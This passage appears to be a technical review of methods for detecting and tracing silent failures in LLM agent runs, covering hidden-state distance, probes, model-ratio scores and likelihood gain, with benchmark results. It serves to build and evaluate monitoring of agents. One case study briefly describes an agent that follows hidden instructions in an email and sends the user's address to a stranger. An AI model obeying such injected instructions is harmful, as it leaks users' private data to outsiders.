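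To reproduce the published signals, the reader model has to be the model that wrote the text. It also needs the exact input, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any reasoning that the log leaves out. Neither study tested whether a different reader model's uncertainty predicts the writing model's mistakes.

Thoria and colleagues also use the name NLL for a different quantity, minus the logarithm of the highest probability at each position, even if the model wrote another token. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.6 but the model writes one with a probability of 0.1, their measure is 0.51, while the NLL of the written token is 2.30. A prefill pass can provide both. The two are equal in the work of Trivedi and colleagues, whose small models always wrote the most likely token.

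An agent trace also contains text from tools and users, and the probabilities that the reader model assigns to that text don't describe the agent's uncertainty. A developer testing curve features on agent runs should therefore calculate them from only the agent's messages in at least one version of the test.

### Detecting silent failures

Naagarajan and Streif directly tested failure detection on agent runs. They define a silent failure as a run in which the agent misses its goal without a crash or an error. Most of the failures in their dataset, SILENT-Bench, are omissions, where the agent stops although it could still complete the task. In one airline run, for example, the agent looked up the customer's details and transferred the customer to a human without changing the reservation.

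The main test used 660 runs by Llama-3.1-8B on the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench. Only 64 of the runs succeeded. τ-bench checks only the final state of the database, so a convincing final message did not affect whether a run counted as a success.

The most accurate detector in the comparison uses hidden states instead of NLL or attention. At each step it takes the hidden state h from the last layer, at the final input token before the agent acts. It then measures how far h is from the hidden states of successful runs:

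z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each number in the hidden state over successful runs, and d is the length of the vector, 4,096 in this model. If the vector had only two numbers, 1 and 3 standard deviations from their means, z would be √((1 + 9) / 2) ≈ 2.24. A run's score is its highest z. The detector requires runs that the developer knows succeeded, but no examples of failure.

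The table gives the AUROC for this detector and several alternatives. Text distance measures how far an embedding of the agent's messages is from the embeddings of messages in successful runs.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Step count | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Text distance | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
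| Prompted judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Hidden-state distance did significantly better than transcript length and text distance. Naagarajan and Streif don't report a significance test against step count, which was almost as accurate on the airline runs. Using the highest z also tends to give longer runs higher scores. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length from the scores, the AUROC of hidden-state distance fell to 0.679.

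The retail runs provide better evidence that the detector measures more than length, but only 18 of them succeeded. In a smaller retail set with five successes, the detector's AUROC was 0.473, about chance.

The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, classified 99% of the runs as failures. Naagarajan and Streif therefore ranked the runs by the probability it gave to "failed" as its first output token, which requires no decoding. This ranking's AUROC was still below 0.5. A successful run can end with the same polite transfer as a failed one, so the transcript may not contain enough information to tell them apart. This result comes from one judge with one prompt, and a judge with access to the task's requirements and the database would probably do better.

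#### Failures without a tool error

Many of these failed runs still contain an error message from a tool, which makes them easier to detect. Naagarajan and Streif therefore compared 73 failed runs in which no tool returned an error with 62 successful runs. Hidden-state distance had an AUROC of 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720), which means that a failed run would score lower than a successful one in more than a third of random pairs. Its AUROC averaged about 0.83 on three sets of airline runs that included failures with tool errors.

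The study did not test NLL or attention on these runs, but both may have trouble with fluent failures. A polite transfer to a human is ordinary text, so its NLL may be low. Plausible false values in tool results can also leave NLL almost unchanged. Attention can trace a symptom back to an earlier step, but when the mistake is an action the agent never took, there may be no symptom to start from and no step to trace it to.

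Hidden-state distance can sometimes reveal a problem that text distance misses. In one retail run, the agent requested an exchange for order #W0000000, a placeholder it had never looked up. The request read like a normal one and its text distance stayed low, but its hidden state was very unusual. Mean NLL might have missed this too, because a string of zeros is easy to predict after the first few. In another run, the agent transferred the customer in its first step, and text distance identified the failure but hidden-state distance did not.

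Confident wrong answers are another kind of fluent failure. Naagarajan and Streif studied these in agents that used a calculator to answer school mathematics and financial questions. Across seven combinations of model and question set, hidden-state distance had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81. Transcript length did better in two of the seven and equally well in one.

### False alarms when failures are rare

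About 90% of the runs in SILENT-Bench failed. A developer would hope for a much lower failure rate in an agent that people use every day, and at a lower rate, all else equal, an alarm is less likely to indicate a real failure.

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 runs fail, and a detector catches half of the failures while flagging 10% of the good runs. It flags 25 of the 50 failed runs and 95 of the 950 good ones. Of its 120 flags, 25 are right, or about 21%. In general,

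precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of runs that fail, r the share of failures that the detector catches, and f the share of good runs that it flags. If only 1% of runs fail, the same detector's precision falls to about 5%. On SILENT-Bench it would be about 98%, although the detector itself would be no better.

Naagarajan and Streif did this calculation for a detector that combines hidden-state distance, text distance and tool errors. When it flagged 10% of good runs, it caught 63% of failures. That gives a precision of 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% do. A stricter threshold that flagged 5% of good runs raised precision to 38% and 10%, respectively, but caught 58% of failures.

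### Putting runs in order for review

The detector in the example is useful for deciding which runs to read first, even though four out of five of its flags are wrong. Reading the 120 flagged runs would find 25 failures, while reading 120 randomly chosen runs would find about six. But the lack of a flag doesn't show that a run succeeded, because 25 of the 880 unflagged runs failed.

A developer can sort the runs by score and read as many from the top as time allows. This requires no threshold, and the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities of failure. Reading a random sample of the low-ranked runs as well gives an estimate of how many failures the ranking misses. Comparing the ranking with one based on step count would show whether the model's signals add anything. This comparison should stay within one type of task, because a normal length for one task may be unusual for another.

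Thoria and colleagues used token uncertainty in a similar way, to test whether a developer could save compute by skipping the comparison of 15 solutions on questions where a model seemed most confident. For Gemma4-31B, the majority answer was wrong on 20 of 196 science questions, and none of those 20 were among the most confident 30%. For Qwen3.5-9B, they could skip the most confident 20% without missing any of the 24 questions with a wrong majority answer.

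These results depended on removing any text after the final answer before calculating the signals. With that text left in, skipping 20% of the questions missed 35% of Gemma's errors, while skipping the same share at random would have missed only about 20%. Closing messages and other text after the last useful action could cause the same problem in a ranking of agent runs, so it is worth checking for.

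Naagarajan and Streif also recommend keeping a record of every alert. Otherwise an organisation could use the detector to remove failed runs quietly instead of investigating them.

Attribution should come only after someone has confirmed the failure, for example by checking the database or running the software's tests. A developer who applied MASPrism to all 120 flagged runs in the example would also get suspect steps for the 95 runs that had succeeded.

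## Other signals that need no decoding

A prefill pass yields more than NLL and attention. Researchers have used the hidden states of a reader model to find suspect steps, compared the probabilities from two related models, predicted whether an answer will be right, and traced what led an agent to a particular action. These methods differ most in what a developer must supply: labelled failures, successful runs, a second model or an action to explain.

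### Linear probes on hidden states

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a hidden state as its input. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, trained probes to tell the source step of a failed run from the other steps. They ran Who&When logs through small open-weight models and represented each step by the hidden state x at its last token. The probe scores the step as

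s(x) = w · (x − μ) / σ + b

Here μ and σ, computed from the training steps, standardise the hidden state, and the weights w and the constant b are learned. The probe's prediction is the step with the highest score. Scoring a new log takes one forward pass and negligible extra arithmetic.

Training requires a label for the source step in every log. Each log has only one such step, so Zheng and colleagues give it extra weight. In a nine-step log, it counts as much as the other eight steps combined.

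The table shows how often the first choice was the labelled source, for three sizes of Qwen2.5. "Best prompt" is the most accurate of three ways of asking the same model for the answer.

| Model | Algorithm-generated: best prompt | Algorithm-generated: probe | Hand-crafted: best prompt | Hand-crafted: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.81% | 36.51% | 10.71% | 25.00% |
| 1.5B | 20.63% | 44.44% | 17.86% | 25.00% |
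| 7B | 14.29% | 47.62% | 7.14% | 28.57% |

For the 1.5B model, the paper's text gives 15.87% as the best prompting result on the algorithm-generated logs, but its results table contains the 20.63% shown here. The probe scores far above both figures.

Zheng and colleagues don't say how they divided the logs into training and test sets. Their percentages all match whole numbers of logs out of 63 for the algorithm-generated part and 28 for the hand-crafted part, so they probably tested on about half of each. If so, the probes were correct on seven or eight of the 28 hand-crafted logs. They also report that the hand-crafted logs average 29 steps, well below the 51.60 of the full set, so they may have left out some of the longest.

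The choice of layer could inflate the probes' results. Zheng and colleagues train a separate probe at two places in every layer, or 56 probes for the 7B model. They don't say which logs they used to choose among them. With 63 test logs, the standard error of an accuracy around 40% is about six points. If they picked the probe that scored best on the test logs, luck could have added several points to the reported accuracy.

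There is no positional baseline either. Naagarajan and Streif got 26.0% on the algorithm-generated logs by always naming the second step, a higher score than any prompting result in the table. A hidden state can encode a step's position in the log, so a probe could learn that the second step is often the source. In 63 logs, the 7B probe found about 14 more sources than always naming the second step would be expected to find, but the 0.5B probe found only about seven more. Training a probe on the step number alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from position.

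#### Information that the answer leaves out

Zheng and colleagues call the difference between probe and prompt a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. In their view, small models hold enough information to identify the source but fail to use it when they answer. Of the three models, the 7B fits this description best because it has the most accurate probe and the least accurate answers.

The comparison gives the probe an advantage, though, because the probe learned from dozens of labelled logs what annotators count as a source and where sources tend to occur, while the prompted model was given no such examples. The results show that hidden states contain information that helps predict the label, but not that the model has identified the wrong step, because the probe may do part of that work itself. A fairer comparison would prompt the model with labelled examples or fine-tune it on the same logs.

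A second experiment tests whether the model's own answer can improve. Zheng and colleagues first find up to five attention heads that most often put their greatest weight on the labelled source at the last token of the prompt. They then find up to five other heads that contribute strongly to the step number in the answer. For a new log, the program selects a step by a vote among the first group, then makes that step's number more likely by adding a vector to the second group's output.

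This procedure, called grafting, beat the best prompt in all 14 combinations of seven models and two kinds of log. With the 0.5B model, it was right on 38.10% of the algorithm-generated logs, slightly more than the probe. With the 7B model, it was right on 30.16%, well below the probe's 47.62%. Grafting needs labelled logs to choose the first group of heads, so some of the improvement may come from those labels.

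A developer who only wants a suspect step could use the heads' vote directly and skip the rest. This would be attention-based tracing with heads chosen for the task, whereas MASPrism averages over all heads in the last layers.

Model capability still matters despite the gap. Zheng and colleagues prompted five recent proprietary models, which were right on 43% to 52% of the algorithm-generated logs and 25% to 39% of the hand-crafted ones. The seven small models reached at most 24% and 18%, respectively, with any prompt. A probe on a 7B model thus comes close to a much stronger judge on short logs. It is a reasonable choice for a developer who already has several dozen labelled failures from the same agent.

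### Comparing a model with its reference

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, reduce the effect of rare wording on NLL by scoring the same text with two versions of a model. One is the final model after reinforcement learning, and the other is a reference model from an earlier stage of its training. They call the resulting score Progress Advantage:

A(s, a) = β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

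Here a is a token that the agent wrote, s is all the text before it, π is the final model's probability and π_ref is the reference model's. The constant β comes from training and scales every token's score equally, so a developer can leave it out when ranking steps. The score is then the NLL under the reference model minus the NLL under the final model.

#### How the ratio cancels rare wording

Suppose the final model gives three tokens the same probability, 0.05. Their NLL is 3.00 in each case, but their ratios can differ:

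| Token | Final model | Reference model | NLL under final model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of a suitable tool | 0.05 | 0.01 | 3.00 | +1.61 |
| Rare surname | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Start of an unhelpful action | 0.05 | 0.20 | 3.00 | −1.39 |

Both models assign the surname the same low probability, so it cancels when the two are compared. The tool name is also rare, but post-training made it five times as likely in this context. Post-training made the unhelpful action less likely, so that action gets the lowest score, which marks it as the suspect step.

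Progress Advantage's subtraction compares two models on the same context. Xu and colleagues used a similar subtraction for tool results, but varied the context instead of the model.

In one run reported by Oh and colleagues, for example, an airline agent correctly refused to cancel a reservation because the airline's rules did not allow it. The final model gave low probabilities to the agent's tool calls and to phrases that mattered to the decision, such as "business class", and most of these had a positive log ratio.

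In the example run about the bridge, the wrong year in step 2 would probably score near zero, because neither model is likely to have information about the bridge.

#### Why the ratio might measure progress

Reinforcement learning commonly rewards a model for good results while penalising it, with strength β, for moving away from the reference model. For this objective, the best possible policy is

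π(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a) / β) / Z(s)

Q(s, a) is the reward expected from then on if the model writes a, after subtracting later penalties. Z(s) makes the probabilities add to one. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

β log [π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = Q(s, a) − β log Z(s)

The last term equals V(s), the value expected from s under the best policy, so the log ratio is Q(s, a) − V(s). Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference the advantage of an action. The equation holds even when the agent can't predict what a tool will return, because Q averages over the possible outputs.

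The proof assumes that training reached the optimum and that the reference is the exact model used to calculate the penalty. Companies rarely release that model. Oh and colleagues mostly use the public base model instead, such as Qwen3.5-9B-Base for Qwen3.5-9B, so the ratio also includes changes from other training stages.

One experiment tested how much this substitution hurts performance, using a 3-billion-parameter model trained to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Progress Advantage chose one of 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. It chose a successful attempt every time with the true reference, but beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points with the base model. Averaging the weights of the base and final models recovered about 60% of the gap. In a second game, where moves sometimes failed at random, the choice of reference made little difference.

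#### Results on agent runs

On Who&When, Oh and colleagues average or otherwise combine the token scores in each step and pick the step with the lowest result as the source of the failure. They report that the method rivals AgenTracer on the hand-crafted logs, but they don't claim this for the algorithm-generated ones. AgenTracer did not clearly beat the last-step rule on the hand-crafted logs, so matching it is weak evidence that the ratio finds the source of a failure.

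The evidence is better for detecting failed runs. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, Progress Advantage had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 with four models. On the retail tasks its AUROC was 0.66 to 0.72, and a judge using Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better with three of the four models. The airline set has only 50 tasks, so the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 0.44 to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B.

Oh and colleagues also compared the ratio with its two parts. Across eight combinations of model and task type, the average AUROC was 0.732 for the ratio, 0.679 for the final model's log-probability and 0.695 for the reference model's. Adding the reference model therefore seems to improve modestly on plain NLL.

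These averages use whichever of 25 ways of combining tokens and steps worked best in each case, which makes all three methods look better than they would on new runs. When Oh and colleagues used one combination for all failure-detection tests, Progress Advantage's average rank among eight methods fell from 1.62 to 3.75. Calculating Progress Advantage requires no labels, but a developer may need some to choose the combination.

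### Learning what successful runs look like

Successful runs are often easier to collect than labelled failures. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a small network on successful runs and look for steps in failed runs that depart from the pattern. Their method, OAT, models how hidden states change during a run. It extends the idea behind SILENT-Bench's hidden-state detector from whole runs to individual steps.

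1. Average the last-layer hidden states over the tokens of each step, and compress the result to 64 numbers.
2. Draw a smooth curve through the steps' vectors in the order of the run.
3. Train a small network on successful runs to reconstruct each vector from the start of the run and the way the curve changes.
4. Apply the network to a failed run and measure the squared distance between the real vector hₜ and the reconstructed vector ĥₜ:

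eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

A large distance marks a suspect step. The network, a neural controlled differential equation, learns how fast an internal state should change as the curve moves. Because the curve passes through all the steps at once, a later step can slightly affect an earlier step's score, which doesn't happen with NLL.

Yeh and colleagues collected 103 successful runs by Qwen3.5-27B on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for tool-using agents. They trained on 80% of these and kept the rest for calibration. The method needs no step labels, but it does require knowing which runs succeeded.

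#### In-domain results

The first test used 88 failed runs from the same benchmark, in which the researchers had marked every step that contributed to the failure. OAT's three highest-scoring steps included at least one marked step in 77.7% of runs. Isolation Forest, an older anomaly detector that scores every step separately, reached 78.4%. OAT ranked the full set of steps better, with an AUROC (the chance that a marked step scores higher than an unmarked one in the same run) of 0.629 against 0.589. Modelling the order of steps therefore helped a little, but OAT still ranked many harmless steps above harmful ones.

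OAT can also flag every step that scores above a threshold instead of always naming three. The threshold is the score that 20% of steps in the calibration runs exceed, so OAT flags about one step in five in successful runs like those used for calibration. An average successful run has about seven steps, so it would receive one or two flags.

#### Results on Who&When

OAT's top three steps included the labelled source in 45.1% of all 184 Who&When logs. Yeh and colleagues compare this with 13.7% for a random step and 11.5% for the first step, but those baselines each pick only one step. Three random picks would include the source about 30% of the time.

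A keyword search may do as well. Duan and colleagues tested one that ranked the source in its top three in 83 of 126 Who&When logs. OAT found the same number of sources in all 184 logs.

OAT's AUROC of 0.758 on these logs is more encouraging. Judging by the average position of the labelled sources, ranking steps from first to last would score roughly 0.6 on the algorithm-generated logs and 0.7 on the hand-crafted ones. So OAT's ranking seems to contain some information beyond position, even though its shortlist isn't clearly better than a simple baseline's.

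To adapt the method to the Who&When logs, Yeh and colleagues adjusted the hidden states so that their variances and correlations matched those from MCP-Atlas. This adjustment used the Who&When logs but no labels. They also used a gate that dampens unfamiliar changes in the curve. The gate raised AUROC on Who&When by 0.172 and lowered it on MCP-Atlas by 0.028. A developer who trains OAT on the agent they want to diagnose may not need the gate.

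#### Speed and the meaning of an anomaly

OAT's claimed speedup of 200 to 5,000 times over prompted judges excludes the time to extract hidden states, on the assumption that the agent's own model saved them during the run. With extraction included, OAT takes about one second per trace on two H200 GPUs, which is 4 to 35 times faster than the judges.

Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that an unusual step may not have caused the failure, and that the step that did may look normal. In some of their case studies, OAT flagged the step where the failure became explicit instead of the step that caused it. OAT therefore has the same weakness as NLL, and it has no separate mechanism for tracing a symptom back to its source. Adding SOAP's attention-based rescoring to OAT's scores would be a natural next experiment.

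### Predicting whether an answer will be right

A prefill pass can also estimate the chance of success before the model writes anything. *IntroLM* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) places a special token after the prompt. A small classifier takes the hidden state at that token as input and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly.

Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues train this token with LoRA, which adds small matrices to a model's existing weights. The added matrices act only at the special token, and the program leaves that token out of the key-value cache, so the prediction doesn't change the model's answer.

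The labels record whether the same model answered earlier questions correctly. For their main experiments, Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer about 137,000 general questions and 97,000 HotpotQA questions, which each come with several passages of text. Another language model compared the answers with the correct ones.

IntroLM reached an AUROC of 0.891 on the general questions and 0.863 on HotpotQA. Most of this performance comes from information already present in the unmodified model, since a plain classifier on the hidden state of the last prompt token reached 0.871 and 0.810. The special token helps more on HotpotQA, where only 14% of the answers were wrong. It raised PR-AUC for wrong answers on that dataset from 0.358 to 0.467.

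IntroLM is intended for routing easy prompts to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Compared with a conventional text classifier, it reduced calls to the large model by up to half at the same reliability. This calculation assumes that the large model always answers correctly.

IntroLM doesn't identify a faulty step, and Hosseini Kasnavieh and colleagues did not test it on agent runs. A developer could try placing a copy of the special token after every step and training it to predict whether the run will succeed. Other tokens can't attend to these copies, so one pass could produce all the predictions. A sharp fall in the predicted chance of success would mark the point where failure becomes predictable. In the example run, this might be the error message in step 4. The method would need a large set of runs with known outcomes, and each outcome depends partly on tool results that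 come after the prediction.

### Explaining a chosen action

Sometimes a developer already knows which action looks wrong and wants to find out what led to it. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, measure how the probability of that action changes as the model reads more of the trace. After each entry i, they calculate the log-probability of the complete action a:

ψᵢ = log P(a | entries 1 to i)

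gᵢ = ψᵢ − ψᵢ₋₁

The gain gᵢ is large if entry i made the action much more likely. Computing it requires no labels and works for successful runs too. Xu and colleagues used action probabilities to test which action the model would take next, whereas here the action is fixed and only the context changes.

Suppose a developer wants to know why the coder in step 3 of the example run asked for the row for 1973. The model might give that request a probability of 0.001 after step 1 and 0.8 after step 2. The log-probability rises from −6.91 to −0.22, a gain of 6.69 that points to the wrong year in step 2. If a later step had repeated the year before the coder acted, step 2 would still have received most of the credit, because the gain goes to the first entry that makes the action likely.

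The result depends on which action the developer chooses. If they start from the final answer, that the bridge opened in 1950, step 4 would probably have the largest gain because the year 1950 first appears there. They would then have to ask why step 4 happened, and then why step 3 did, before reaching step 2.

The program has to score the action again after each entry, but it can reuse the cached keys and values of the trace. For a 100-token action and 50 earlier entries, this adds 5,000 tokens of computation. Without a cache, the model would have to process about half a million tokens for a 20,000-token trace.

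Once they have found the important entries, Qian and colleagues score each sentence in them. They measure how far the action's probability falls when the sentence is removed and how much of it remains when the model is given only that sentence, then add the two results. In one case, an agent read an email containing hidden instructions and sent the user's address to a stranger. The email had the highest gain, and the sentence with the instructions had the highest score within it.

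A high gain doesn't mean an entry was wrong. In another case, an agent correctly answered two questions about a document, and the user's request had the highest gain. The method shows what made an action likely, but a person still has to judge whether that was a good reason.

The evidence is thin. Qian and colleagues tested eight traces they had constructed, using Llama-3.1-70B both as the agent and to calculate the scores. The highest-ranked sentence matched the human annotations 93.75% of the time, compared with 81.25% for removing sentences alone. These figures would fit 15 and 13 correct answers out of 16. The test covered only sentences within the entries selected by the first stage, so only case studies show whether the gain finds the right entry, and they don't measure how often it does.

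### Choosing a signal

No study has compared all these signals on the same logs with the same reader model, so developers can't choose between them on published accuracy alone. The choice should depend first on what data is available. A developer with no labels can start with NLL and attention, and add Progress Advantage if the reader model has a public base version. A few dozen failures with labelled sources are enough to try a probe, and about a hundred successful runs are enough to try OAT.

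Trying several signals takes little extra work, because one pass of the reader model can produce NLL, hidden states and the attention rows for selected steps, and the same labelled test set can be used to evaluate them all.

| Signal | Access needed | Labels needed | Passes | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL and attention (MASPrism) | Token probabilities and attention weights | None to run | Two | Which earlier steps do the surprising steps attend to? |
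| SOAP | Hidden states, attention weights and earlier failed traces | A few source steps, to choose settings | One if the trace is short | Which step is unusual, given what follows it? |
| Linear probe | Hidden states | Source step of each training log | One | Which step resembles earlier sources? |
| Progress Advantage | Token probabilities from a model and its reference | None to run | One per model | Which action did post-training make less likely? |
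| OAT | Hidden states | Which training runs succeeded | One, plus a small network | Which step departs from the pattern of successful runs? |
| IntroLM | Model weights, to add a trained token | Whether the model's earlier answers were right | One | Will this model answer this prompt correctly? |
| Likelihood gain | Token probabilities | None, but someone must choose an action | One over the trace, plus a short one per entry | Which entry made this action likely? |
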